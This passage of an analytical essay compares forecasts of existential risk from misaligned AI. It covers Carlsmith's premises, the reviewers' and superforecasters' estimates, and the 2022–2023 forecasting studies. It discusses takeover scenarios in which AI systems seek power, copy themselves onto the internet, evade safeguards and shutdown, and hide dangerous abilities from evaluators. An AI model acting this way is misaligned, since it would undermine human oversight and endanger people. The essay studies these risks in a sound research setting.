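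He also explains how they could fail. A lasting solution probably has to change at least one of the causes of the problem: the difficulty of alignment, the temptation to use risky systems, or the number of people able to use them. Some misaligned systems might also behave well for years after release and seek power only once other failures had thrown society into disorder.

Course-correction also affects the earlier premises. Carlsmith expects a good number of warning shots before the damage reaches a trillion dollars, so the damage premise holds only if people respond to them inadequately. The premise about alignment difficulty also depends partly on institutions, because it concerns systems that are attractive to use, and a company that fears lawsuits or regulation will be less attracted to a system that may be misaligned.

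The disempowerment premise depends on more than correction. A system that seeks power also has to get it, and Carlsmith lists things that would help, including computing power, money, human workers or automated factories, and ways to avoid detection. Someone who thinks no AI system could obtain enough of these will give the premise a low probability even if they expect governments to do nothing.

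### What the reviewers thought

Twelve reviewers of Carlsmith's argument allowed their comments to be published in a comparable form. Their estimates of the total risk ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%. *Alignment report reviewer questions* (Aschenbrenner, 2021) made the fullest case that correction would be easy. The table gives the answers of the ten reviewers who estimated probabilities for at least five of the premises.

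| Reviewer | Feasibility | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | Damage | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Reviewer's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Ben Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
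| Eli Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Neel Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Christian Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| David Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| David Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | – | 2% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |

Wallace, a philosopher, resembles David in the earlier example. He thinks things would probably go very badly if misaligned systems were in use, but he gives only a 10% chance that anyone will be able to build such systems by 2070. The software engineer has the same total for different reasons. The engineer expected warning shots and the responses to them to prevent the trillion dollars of damage, but put the chance of disempowerment at 90% if that damage occurred. Someone who saw only this last estimate would mistake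 the engineer for one of the group's pessimists about society.

Soares gave a total above 77% without using all six premises. He expects society's response to be so incompetent that it could fail even if alignment were not especially hard. His low opinion of institutions therefore affects his estimate at a step that sounds purely technical.

Aschenbrenner observes that human society already consists of badly behaved agents that keep one another in check. His example is China, which he describes as misaligned and probably power-seeking, with the brainpower of 1.4 billion people and the world's second-largest military, but still contained by other countries. He expects a misaligned AI system to meet similar opposition, including from AI systems that defend computer networks or fight for rival armies. If it needed more computing power, the US Navy could intercept shipments and missiles could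 destroy its data centers. A particularly scary warning shot might lead to a moratorium, during which people could use narrower AI systems to work on alignment. He would worry much more if one system's abilities could leap ahead suddenly, or if many systems could deceive people together over a long period.

Carlsmith replies to the review that competition among humans has not given chimpanzees any power. AI systems could likewise keep each other in check while people lost control to all of them. If nobody knows how to align advanced systems, those built for defense will be misaligned too. He doubts that a moratorium is likely, because a system would have to be dangerous enough to frighten the whole world but too weak to succeed, and that range may be narrow. Smaller power grabs might go uncorrected. For example, a system that copied itself onto the internet and made money there could become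 one more problem that society tolerates.

The comparison with China helps Aschenbrenner only if AI systems do not become far more capable than humans and the tools humans control, because China is made up of people who are about as capable as the people opposing them. Carlsmith agrees that early systems might help researchers align later ones. Their disagreement here is largely about technology, though it looks like one about society's ability to correct course.

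### Superforecasting the premises

Good Judgment, a company that employs superforecasters, asked 21 of them to review the same argument. It classed ten of them as AI experts. Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker where Carlsmith worked, recommended a contract of $231,000 for the project.

The 21 forecasters worked alone at first and submitted their probabilities in September 2022. Good Judgment then put the questions on a platform where they could challenge one another, and more superforecasters added their own forecasts. Everyone could revise their forecasts one last time in May 2023. This exercise was separate from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament.

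| Premise | Median of the 21 working alone | Final median, May 2023 | Carlsmith, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | 67.5% | 80% | 65% |
| Incentives | 85% | 90% | 80% |
| Alignment difficulty | 50% | 58% | 40% |
| Damage | 30% | 25% | 65% |
| Disempowerment | 13.5% | 5% | 40% |
| Catastrophe | 76.5% | 40% | 95% |
| Total | 0.3% | 1% | 5% |

The superforecasters' final medians for the first three premises multiply to 42%, twice Carlsmith's 21%, but they were far less worried than he was about what would happen once such systems were in use. Their low total should therefore not be attributed to doubts about AI progress or to a belief that alignment is easy.

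They also disagreed a good deal among themselves. Of the 21 who first worked alone, ten put the probability of disempowerment at 10% or less and three put it at 40% or more. Their probabilities for the damage premise ranged from 0.001% to 100%.

The 1% total covers only catastrophes up to 2070. In a separate question, the superforecasters gave a 6% chance that, if artificial general intelligence exists by 2070, losing control of it would cause extinction or drastically curtail humanity's future by 2200. They gave a 40% chance that it will exist by 2070, which implies a risk of about 2.4%. Like the skeptics in the 2023 study, they may expect some of the risk to come after 2070.

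### Dividing up a gap

Because these estimates are products, the ratios between two people's premises multiply to the ratio between their totals. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, which lets us give each premise a share of the gap:

share of a premise = log(first person's probability ÷ second person's probability) ÷ log(first person's total ÷ second person's total)

Each total here is the product of its premises' probabilities, because otherwise the premises' shares of the gap between the two estimates would not add up to 100%. Carlsmith's product is 5.14%, about 24.6 times the superforecasters' 0.21%, which uses their final medians. He considers disempowerment eight times as likely as they do (40% against 5%), which accounts for 65% of the gap on a log scale (log 8 / log 24.6).

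The table below applies the same calculation to Aschenbrenner, who was more optimistic than Carlsmith, and to Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI progress and was more pessimistic. A negative share means the difference on that premise narrows the gap.

| Premise | Share of the gap between Carlsmith and the superforecasters | Share of his gap with Aschenbrenner | Share of his gap with Kokotajlo |
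|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | −6% | 42% | 8% |
| Incentives | −4% | 0% | 6% |
| Alignment difficulty | −12% | 0% | 29% |
| Damage | 30% | 0% | 15% |
| Disempowerment | 65% | 30% | 40% |
| Catastrophe | 27% | 28% | 1% |
| Ratio of the larger product to the smaller | 25 | 9.9 | 8.5 |

If we count only the disempowerment premise as a judgment about correction, such judgments account for 65% of the gap with the superforecasters and 40% of the gap with Kokotajlo. Adding the damage premise, which also depends on how people respond to warnings, raises these shares to 95% and 56%. Kokotajlo's comments are consistent with these estimates, since he saw many ways in which suitable warning shots might never arrive and did not expect an adequate response if they did.

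The result for the superforecasters does not depend much on their discussion, since disempowerment already accounts for 62% of the gap when calculated from their September 2022 medians. Comparing Kokotajlo directly with their final medians gives a ratio of about 209. Disempowerment accounts for 55% of that gap, and damage for another 24%. The ratio is close to the one between the concerned and skeptic groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study.

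Aschenbrenner named correction and catastrophe as his two main disagreements with the argument, but the largest share of the gap comes from his belief that developers probably won't be able to build such systems by 2070. The final premise accounts for almost as much of the gap as disempowerment does. He thought systems that escaped correction would probably have only subtly wrong values, which might even be better than human ones. That belief lowers his estimate without requiring any confidence in institutions.

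The size of the change in percentage points again depends on who changes their mind. If Carlsmith accepted the superforecasters' 5% for disempowerment, his total would fall from 5.1% to 0.6%. If the superforecasters accepted his 40%, the product of their medians would rise only from 0.2% to 1.7%.

Agreement about AI progress would not narrow the gap between the two estimates. If both sides became certain of the first two premises, Carlsmith's product would rise to 9.9% and the superforecasters' to 0.29%, and the ratio between them would grow from 25 to 34.

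### Why the shares are rough

Beliefs about course-correction may account for less or more of the gap than the 65% attributed to the disempowerment premise. They could account for less because the premise also depends on whether uncorrected AI systems could disempower humanity. To illustrate with invented components, suppose Carlsmith's 40% came from a 50% chance that correction fails and an 80% chance that uncorrected systems then succeed, and the superforecasters' 5% came from chances of 25% and 20%. Correction would then account for only 22% of the whole gap, and beliefs about what AI systems can do would account for the other 43 points. The share for correction could also be larger than 65%, because beliefs about correction affect the damage and alignment premises too.

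Another problem is that the median estimates for the premises may not multiply to the median total. The superforecasters' final medians multiply to 0.2%, but the median of their totals was 1%. In September 2022 the product was higher than the median total, at 0.9% compared with 0.3%. This can happen even when each forecaster's total equals the product of their own estimates. If one person gives two premises 90% and 10%, a second gives them 10% and 90%, and a third gives both 50%, their totals are 9%, 9% and 25%. The median total is 9%, but the median for each premise is 50%, and those medians multiply to 25%.

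Some of the forecasters were also inconsistent, or counted routes to catastrophe that the premises leave out. One gave probabilities for the premises that multiply to 0.4% but an overall estimate of 15%. If we use the superforecasters' stated total of 1%, Carlsmith's estimate is only about five times theirs, the formula gives disempowerment a share of 127%, and the shares of the six premises no longer add up to 100%.

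The shares are also hard to interpret when two totals are close. The anonymous engineer's premises multiply to 2.3%, a little under half of Carlsmith's product. Damage accounts for 229% of that gap and disempowerment for −99%, because the engineer was much more optimistic than Carlsmith about damage but much more pessimistic about disempowerment.

Long chains of premises may also push estimates down. People are often reluctant to give a premise a very high probability, and they may not fully imagine how different the world would be if all the earlier premises had come true. Six premises at 80% each multiply to 26%, and someone who thought the risk was 60% would need to assign the premises about 92% on average. Critics call this the multiple-stage fallacy. Kokotajlo raised the concern, and his overall estimate of 65% was well above the 44% that his premises imply.

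The same reluctance would raise risk estimates if the steps were conditions for survival. Soares thought that survival, rather than catastrophe, required many things to go right, and six such requirements at 80% each would leave a 74% risk of catastrophe. Carlsmith added versions of his argument with fewer premises and with positive wording to guard against these effects. He still wanted to split claims up, and replied in *Draft report on existential risk from power seeking AI*, a forum discussion of his argument, that leaving a claim whole can hide how many things have to be true for it to hold.

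Nanda suggested making warning shots a separate premise. Forecasters could then estimate separately whether a clear warning will come, whether people will respond well enough, and whether AI systems would take over if the response was inadequate. The second estimate would measure trust in course-correction much more directly than the disempowerment premise does.

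## The reasons forecasters gave in the 2022 tournament and its 2023 follow-up

A probability alone does not show how much a forecaster trusts institutions, so the forecaster's reasons matter. The Forecasting Research Institute asked forecasters to explain their numbers in a large 2022 tournament and again in the 2023 study whose concerned and skeptic groups ended at 20% and 0.12%.

### The tournament and its forecasts

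The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants, 80 of them superforecasters and 89 experts. The experts included AI researchers, graduate students with backgrounds in synthetic biology, and think-tank researchers who study existential risk in general. Over four stages, participants revised their forecasts and reasons while working with a team, and each team wrote up its members' main arguments.

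The organizers could not wait until 2100 to reward the best forecasters, so for questions about years after 2030 they asked participants to predict one another's forecasts as well as make their own. They gave the highest scores to those who predicted the others' forecasts most accurately, and offered bonuses to those who did this well and also wrote persuasive explanations. This gives participants a reason to think hard and listen to each other, but it measures how well they know the other participants, who could all be wrong.

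| AI risk by 2100 | Median AI expert | Median superforecaster | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe (AI kills at least 10% of humanity) | 12% | 2.13% | 5.6 |
| Extinction (including any outcome that leaves fewer than 5,000 people) | 3% | 0.38% | 7.9 |

The experts thought extinction about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did, and a catastrophe more than five times as likely. On a log scale, the gap in the catastrophe forecasts makes up over four-fifths of the gap in the extinction forecasts, though this division is rough because the figures are medians. The groups disagreed mainly about whether AI would ever kill hundreds of millions of people, and much less about whether humanity could stop or survive the disaster after that. If trust in society explains the gap, it must mostly be trust that people would act early enough to prevent such a disaster.

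After the tournament, the organizers asked participants to suppose that AGI would exist by 2070. Among the 78 superforecasters who answered, the median risk of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%. Among just over 20 experts, it rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' median fell from nine times the superforecasters' to six times, so agreeing on when AGI would exist closed only a small part of the gap. Extending the period to 2200 closed more of it, with medians of 3% and 7%. Superforecasters apparently think that AGI would take a long time to cause extinction, if it did. They may think that AI systems would gain power slowly or that society would hold them off for some decades, and the medians are consistent with either belief.

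The forecasts may also reflect a general attitude. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that participants who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher estimates for engineered diseases and nuclear war. Distrust of institutions would produce this pattern, since governments have to manage all three dangers, but so would a gloomy temperament or a habit of giving large numbers. General distrust cannot fully explain the gap between experts and superforecasters on AI, because the two groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. An explanation based on trust in society would also have to account for why both groups trust it to about the same degree with nuclear weapons.

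Few people changed their minds during four months of discussion. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked for evidence for what they already believed, and did so more freely on questions whose answers would never embarrass them. The researchers point out that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and overestimated how worried other participants were.

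The disagreement may also have simpler explanations. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. One participant recalled that feedback often took more than a week to arrive, by which time they had forgotten the details. The experts were also an unusual group, since about 42% of them had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on existential risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

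### What the teams wrote about human response

The teams argued mostly about whether advanced enough AI would exist in time and whether it would have a practical way to kill so many people. How people would respond was a less prominent topic, and it usually came up when the teams discussed whether people would give AI systems much power.

The more optimistic forecasters expected people to keep AI away from anything too dangerous. One team saw no reason to put AI in charge of nuclear weapons, because the delays in nuclear warfare leave little to gain from faster decisions. Another reported that its optimists thought "regulation and control would develop if/when AI become a risk". A forecaster suggested that the countries where most AGI researchers want to live could pass laws steering them toward safer work. If all this failed, an AI system would still need chips, mines and robot factories,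 and several of the world's armed forces would probably try to destroy them.

One team also thought that people tend to underestimate "defense" when they have no past cases to go by. The superforecasters and experts arrived at this idea, which is close to Schubert's sleepwalk bias, while making numerical forecasts.

The pessimists expected the same institutions to behave differently. They argued that armed forces have a reason to hand decisions over to AI because they want to respond faster to a suspected nuclear attack. Companies seeking profits have a reason to let AI run important systems because it will often be cheaper and more convenient. Many people may dismiss the threat because it is so strange, and those who take it seriously also have to worry about other dangers, such as car accidents and cancer. One forecaster thought safety research was falling behind, and cited a separate contest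 in which forecasters had underestimated progress on most AI benchmarks but overestimated it on the one related to safety.

Much of this disagreement is about speed. Regulation that develops when AI becomes a risk will work if people can tell when that happens and have some years to respond. One team worried that AGI might arrive unexpectedly after someone quadrupled the size of a model, leaving companies and governments no chance to prepare.

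The summaries don't reliably show how much each argument mattered, because the team could include any argument somebody had made, whether or not it had affected anyone's forecast. They do show that superforecasters cited trust in institutions as early as 2022, though the superforecasters put more emphasis on timing and on the difficulty of killing everyone.

### What the accuracy check can and cannot test

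By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the Forecasting Research Institute reports that superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate on these questions. The accuracy of the best and worst groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. All the groups did much better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters generally failed to beat the simple rules of predicting no change or extending the current trend.

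Both groups had underestimated AI progress. On three benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad, the experts had given an average probability of 24.6% to what happened, and the superforecasters 9.7%. An AI system reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad in July 2025, which the experts had thought 8.6% likely and the superforecasters 2.3%.

The AI questions that have closed measured what AI can do, so their results don't show that the people who distrust institutions were right. A forecaster can be badly wrong about AI capabilities and still be right about how governments and companies will respond to them. Suppose that two superforecasters both thought a gold medal very unlikely by 2025. One considers extinction unlikely because they think AGI is a century away, and the other because they expect regulators to step in. The medal weakens the first argument directly but affects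 the second only indirectly, because regulators now have less time.

The climate questions came a little closer to testing how institutions respond to a danger that people noticed long ago. The superforecasters' median forecast for 2024 was 0.32 million tons of carbon dioxide captured from the air, and the experts' was 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Both groups were also too optimistic about the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity. So society responded more slowly than either group expected, at least with these technologies. However, the technologies may have been harder to develop than forecasters thought, and neither result shows what a government would do about a dangerous AI model.

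The Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy on the short-run questions that had closed and their estimates of any of the long-term risks, so short-run accuracy also gives little reason to prefer either side's view of the long run.

### Who took part in the 2023 study

Rosenberg and colleagues designed the 2023 study partly to answer critics of the tournament, who suspected that the experts had been the wrong people or that the two sides had not engaged with each other's arguments. The researchers chose 11 skeptics from participants who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% and explained their forecasts well. For the concerned group, they wanted 11 people who would probably put the risk of existential catastrophe above 10%. They started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, then searched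 more widely among safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject.

This method guarantees a wide gap. The organizers did not seek people whose estimates fell between 1% and 10%, the range that included the tournament's median AI expert. Partly for this reason, the final medians in the 2023 study differ by a factor of about 170, compared with a factor of eight on the tournament's question, which was about extinction alone. Because participants were selected for disagreeing, the gap between the two groups, though real, is weak evidence of how far apart most informed people are.

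The groups are also small enough that each median is one person's forecast. Because the concerned members came to the organizers largely through Open Philanthropy and the effective altruism movement, many of them may have learned to think about AI risk from the same people and essays. Someone who works in government and worries about AI because of what they have seen there might have given quite different reasons. The skeptics, most of them superforecasters, also came from a small community whose members often discuss forecasts together.

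Over eight weeks, the skeptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project, and the concerned participants spent a median of 31. The skeptics read a series of essays on AI by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, and most of them attended question-and-answer sessions with specialists in AI risk. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. They tried to summarize each other's views, then looked for questions whose answers might change their minds. The participants and organizers came up with about 250 such questions.

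### Why some estimates changed

The skeptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12% over the eight weeks, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. On a log scale, this closed about 7% of the gap. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Five skeptics raised theirs, four lowered theirs and one corrected a typing error.

Three of the six who lowered their estimates said they did so because of how people were responding to AI. OpenAI had just released GPT-4, an unusually capable language model for its time, and politicians and the public were beginning to pay attention. One participant went from 60% to 30%, partly because international coordination and a slowdown in AI research now seemed more likely. Another went from 25% to 20% because influential people were taking the risk more seriously than expected. The third, the participant who had originally given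 regulation little thought, now expected the European Union and the United States to adopt rules that would meaningfully reduce the risk.

Of the other three, one had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived, another had come to think that AI might take over without causing an existential catastrophe as the study defined it, and the third gave no reason.

These revisions are the best evidence from either study that beliefs about course-correction affect people's estimates, because the participants were reacting to real events rather than imagining how they would react. But they had mostly seen people recognizing the danger, and still had to guess whether anyone would act on it adequately or in time. The changes were also modest compared with the gap between these participants and the skeptics. The participant who halved their estimate was still at 30%, or 250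 times the skeptics' final median.

Rosenberg and colleagues note that concerned participants often said they would change their estimates little if particular policies came into force, yet several later lowered them considerably, citing policymakers' interest. People may be bad at predicting their own reactions, or they may have lowered their estimates for some other reason and found an explanation afterward. More charitably, they may learn little from a single policy but see a sudden change in public opinion as a sign that many policies may follow.

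### Four sources of long-term disagreement

Rosenberg and colleagues list three main sources of disagreement besides the adequacy of society's response: how long AI will take to far surpass humans in all relevant domains, how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction, and whether killing every human would remain difficult even for advanced AI. They do not estimate how much each contributes, but some of the participants' other forecasts give a rough idea.

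Timing is clearly part of the disagreement, although the groups gave similar forecasts on one question about it. The skeptics' median probability that AI will outperform humans in over 95% of economically relevant areas of thinking by 2100 was 90%, and the concerned group's was 88%. But when Rosenberg and colleagues asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the skeptics' median answer was 2450 and the concerned group's was 2045. Three skeptics said it would never happen. Skeptics argued that some important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind software, and that businesses take longer to adopt new technology than its inventors expect.

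Slow adoption of AI protects people even if nobody notices a danger. A hospital that takes 15 years to approve an AI system because its purchasing department is slow limits the harm a misaligned system could do there, without correcting course. Some of the skeptics' apparent faith in institutions may be an expectation that institutions will adopt AI slowly. If so, a competitive rush to adopt AI should worry these skeptics even if governments appeared to be doing a good job.

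The skeptics' forecasts for the distant future also suggest that they had limited faith in society's ability to correct its mistakes. The organizers asked about very bad outcomes, including extinction, the loss of half the population and a severe fall in human well-being. The skeptics put the chance of at least one of these happening in the next thousand years at 30%, not far below the concerned group's 40%. The concerned group expected most of the danger before 2100, while the skeptics gave 7.6% before 2100, 12% for the following century and 20% for the centuries after that. (Medians for separate periods need not add up to the median for the whole.)

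The groups' forecasts for different kinds of harm from AI by 2100 help separate trust in society from beliefs about AI itself.

| Outcome by 2100 | Concerned median | Skeptic median | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI intentionally causes human extinction | 12% | 0.02% | 600 |
| AI unintentionally causes human extinction | 3% | 0.01% | 300 |
| People use AI to cause human extinction | 0.5% | 0.03% | 17 |
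| People misuse AI and human well-being falls severely | 2% | 4% | 0.5 |

The gap between the skeptics and the concerned group is far smaller for misuse, and the skeptics were more worried than the concerned group about misuse that makes life much worse. This suggests that the disagreement about extinction isn't just a matter of skeptics having more faith in governments and companies, since that faith should also make them much less worried about misuse, which police and regulators would have to prevent. Beliefs about what goals AI systems will have, or what they will be able to do, may explain a good deal of the disagreement. Skeptics might instead trust engineers to keep AI systems under control without trusting governments to restrain people, which would still be a belief about course-correction, but a narrower one than confidence in society.

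Disagreement about how hard it would be to kill everyone also explains some of the gap. The concerned group gave a 32% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, and the skeptics gave 1%. On a log scale, this 32-fold difference is about two-thirds of the gap between their existential catastrophe forecasts. The remaining third reflects what forecasters think would happen next, including whether people in remote places would survive. Rosenberg and colleagues add that skeptics may expect society to respond successfully to an extreme catastrophe, so beliefs about course-correction could explain part of this third too.

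### The arguments about society's response

When the study ended, the participants named the three best arguments on each side. Rosenberg and colleagues sorted the skeptics' arguments for low risk and the concerned participants' arguments for high risk into six groups each. One of the skeptics' arguments was that humans will probably solve alignment and control, and one of the concerned participants' arguments was that short-term incentives could make AI companies careless. By this count, society's response was a regular theme but not the main one. The count probably understates its importance, because the skeptics also argued that many things would have to go wrong, which includes people failing to intervene, and the concerned participants argued that many things would have to go right, which includes people intervening successfully.

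One skeptic complained that AI experts underestimate how many guardrails there will be and "the merit of very good but not perfect guardrails". How much merit imperfect guardrails have depends on what people do after one works. If a safeguard stops 99% of a misaligned system's attempts to escape human control, and the developer carries on as before after each attempt, the chance that at least one of the first hundred succeeds is 63%, assuming the attempts are independent. If the developer instead shuts the system down and fixes it after the first attempt the safeguard catches, the risk from that system stays close to 1%.

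Another skeptic expected people to try to stop AI systems or shut them down as the systems caused more harm or began to threaten human power. A third thought the debate paid too much attention to technical advances, because humans will decide how to use AI, and their decisions will involve politics and regulation. Skeptics also expected developers to test systems and restrict them before they became superintelligent, and one argued that a system below that level could not deceive people well enough to escape detection.

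The concerned participants understood this argument. When asked for the skeptics' best points, one wrote that dangers would be apparent before they became critical, and another that people would have time to learn by trial and error. But the concerned participants did not think the people in charge would use that time well. One said that leading AI companies neglect straightforward safety measures they could take today, and that even those would not be enough. On this view, the companies' present behavior is evidence of how they will behave later. A skeptic could answer that companies are relaxed now because today's systems are not very dangerous, and that they will become more careful when they have to be.

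Concerned participants also doubted that countries would cooperate. One argued that if everyone expects AGI to be worth a fortune, access to the best models becomes a strategic advantage and agreement on safety becomes harder. The skeptics tended to assume that fear of AI would grow with its capabilities, while this participant thought the temptation to seek that advantage would grow too. Both are plausible, and which grows faster probably depends on whether the danger or the profits become obvious first.

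Another argument was that some developers will not cooperate. One concerned participant expected somebody eventually to give a highly intelligent system an open-ended goal. Carefully limited systems would then help little, because the limits that made them safe would also keep them from stopping the dangerous one. If this is right, guardrails at responsible companies are not enough, and governments would have to prevent anyone from building the dangerous system. The same participant suggested that skeptics might reply that if AI improves smoothly, many systems may have nearly equal ability, and most of them could have reasons to uphold the existing social and economic order.

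Forecasters presumably found the arguments they gave persuasive, but those arguments may not be what produced their forecasts. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that some of the disagreement comes from broader views about how the world works. The skeptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, and they tended to distrust theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned participants gave more weight to such arguments and started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been disastrous for others. Someone with either outlook can easily find reasons to trust or distrust institutions. We would also expect this if Karger and colleagues are right that forecasters look for evidence to confirm their beliefs about the distant future.

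### Powerful AI that people do not widely use

Rosenberg and colleagues asked for the probability that, by 2100, powerful AI would be developed but not widely deployed, and would not cause extinction. This forecast comes closer than the others to measuring whether people expect restraint. The skeptics' median was 20.4%, and the concerned group's was 4%.

This difference in trust explains little of the gap in risk, though it seems large. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that powerful AI would exist by 2100. After subtracting the cases without wide deployment, the skeptics are left with about 70% and the concerned group with 84%, a ratio of 1.2. If the danger were the same in every case where people deployed the technology, this difference would account for about 4% of the gap on a log scale.

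The share could be larger if people held back selectively. Suppose one in five powerful AI systems would be catastrophic if widely used, and people declined to deploy exactly those. They would leave only a fifth of the systems unused but remove nearly all of the risk. A skeptic with this in mind would be relying heavily on course-correction, because somebody would have to identify the dangerous systems and persuade everyone else not to use them.

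The question's wording makes it impossible to tell how many skeptics reasoned this way. It gave coordinated human decisions as one reason people might not deploy powerful AI, but it also allowed for prohibitive costs or any other reason. One forecaster could have answered 20% because they expected a strict international treaty, and another because they expected prohibitively high electricity costs.

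## What the two sides' conditional forecasts show

Rosenberg and colleagues also asked participants in the 2023 study narrower, less ambiguous questions about 37 possible events. The answers to all but one would be known by about 2030. Some of the questions bear directly on course-correction, such as whether the United States will require safety tests for AI and whether an AI system will cause a major disaster.

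For each event, participants gave their current estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100, the chance that the event would happen, and the risk if it did. The researchers used these three numbers to calculate the risk if the event did not happen. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of 33 quick questions and about an hour on each of four in-depth ones. Not everyone answered every question, and only five of the eleven concerned participants answered some of the quick ones.

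### Scoring a possible crux

The study's main measure of a crux, the value of information, depends on how far each possible answer would move a forecaster's risk estimate. To measure a move from an old estimate p to a new estimate q, Rosenberg and colleagues used a standard formula from information theory, the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

change(q, p) = q × log(q ÷ p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q) ÷ (1 − p))

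This is the average gain in accuracy from replacing p with q if q is correct, under a scoring rule that takes the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to whatever happened. The value of information weights the two possible changes by their probabilities, with logarithms to base 10:

value of information = P(yes) × change(risk if yes, current risk) + P(no) × change(risk if no, current risk)

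The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, an online archive of the study's data and code, includes forecasts from a skeptic under the alias Eve. Eve saw a 15% chance of a set of AI-assisted cyberattacks but would have put the risk of catastrophe at 3% whether or not they happened, so the question had no value of information for Eve.

The researchers chose a logarithmic measure because they think a change from 0.1% to 0.2% is often more significant than one from 15% to 18%. But their formula still scores the second change almost nine times as high as the first, so they also divided each score by its maximum, which is what the forecaster would gain from learning for certain whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe.

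The value of discrimination is how much the answer should narrow or widen the gap between two people. The formula measures the gap between estimates A and B by adding the changes in both directions:

gap(A, B) = change(A, B) + change(B, A)

value of discrimination = gap now − [p × gap if yes + (1 − p) × gap if no]

Here p is the geometric mean of the two people's odds for the event, converted back to a probability. If the formula gives a positive value, the two people should end up closer together on average, and if it gives a negative value, they should end up further apart.

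### Blake, Yael and the evaluators

The question that would most reduce the disagreement between the two groups was whether evaluators would find certain dangerous abilities in AI by the end of 2030. METR, known as ARC Evals during the study, assesses whether leading AI systems could pose catastrophic risks. For a "yes", METR or a similar project would have to conclude that leading models can work out how to copy themselves without human help, acquire the resources they need, and avoid deactivation outside a controlled environment. Realistic tests would count, so no model would have to escape.

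This question, in either its quick or its in-depth version, was the best one for narrowing the gap in 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one skeptic and one concerned participant. Rosenberg and colleagues use Blake, a skeptic, and Yael, a concerned participant, to illustrate the in-depth version because the share of their gap it would close was the median among all the pairs.

| | Now | If evaluators find the abilities | If they do not |
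|---|---|---|---|
| Yael's risk estimate | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| Blake's risk estimate | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Gap in percentage points | 22.7 | 30.3 | 19.2 |
| Gap by the study's formula | 0.493 | 0.696 | 0.401 |

Yael gave a 31.5% chance that evaluators would find the abilities and Blake gave 15%, which makes the compromise 22.17%. Weighting the two possible gaps in the last row by this probability gives an expected gap of 0.466, about 5.3% less than the current gap. Rosenberg and colleagues report 5.35%, and the difference comes from rounding.

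They also say that the expected gap falls from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48. That is 5.35% below 22.7, so the researchers apparently applied a percentage from their logarithmic measure to a gap in percentage points. Weighting the gaps in percentage points instead gives about 21.7, a reduction of 4.6%. By either calculation, the answer would leave about 95% of the disagreement in place.

Yael's own forecasts cannot produce even this small reduction. At Yael's probability of 31.5%, the two possible risk estimates average to 22.9%, where Yael started. The expected gap shrinks because the compromise probability of the outcome that would raise Yael's risk estimate is lower than Yael's own. On any question, two people who agree on how likely an event is, and whose forecasts are consistent, cannot expect the answer to bring them closer together on this measure. A positive value of discrimination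 therefore always means that they disagree about the event's probability.

Most participants would be more worried if evaluators found the abilities. The median skeptic would raise their risk forecast from 0.1% to 1%, but thought such a finding only 1% likely. Much of the expected narrowing of the gap between the two sides comes from the case where seven years pass without the abilities appearing, which would lower the median concerned participant's forecast from 25% to about 23%.

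Some participants also considered how people would respond. Zoe, who was in the concerned group, would be a little less worried after a "yes", because it would mean people were testing systems well enough to catch the behavior. Riley, also concerned, thought a "yes" would make an adequate policy response more likely but also mean dangerous AI was closer. James, a skeptic, expected people to step up their work on alignment and guardrails. Ume's estimate would fall furthest, from 60% to 3%. Ume thought a misaligned system with these abilities would be unlikely to show them to its testers, so a system that did show them would probably be aligned.

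### The policy and disaster questions

The table below gives the median forecasts on the questions most closely related to course-correction. The last column gives the value of discrimination as a percentage of the current gap, for the median pair. Two of the questions use a list of twelve ideas for US AI policy that Luke Muehlhauser published through Open Philanthropy in April 2023.

| Event by 2030 | Chance of event: concerned / skeptic | Concerned risk: if yes / if no | Skeptic risk: if yes / if no | Value of discrimination |
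|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required testing (quick): the US government "implements regulation requiring testing of AI systems before they are deployed" | 80% / 10% | 21% / 21% | 0.10% / 0.10% | −0.03% |
| Muehlhauser policies (quick): "at least 4" of the twelve ideas "are being implemented" | 65% / 15% | 20% / 22.9% | 0.10% / 0.10% | −7.10% |
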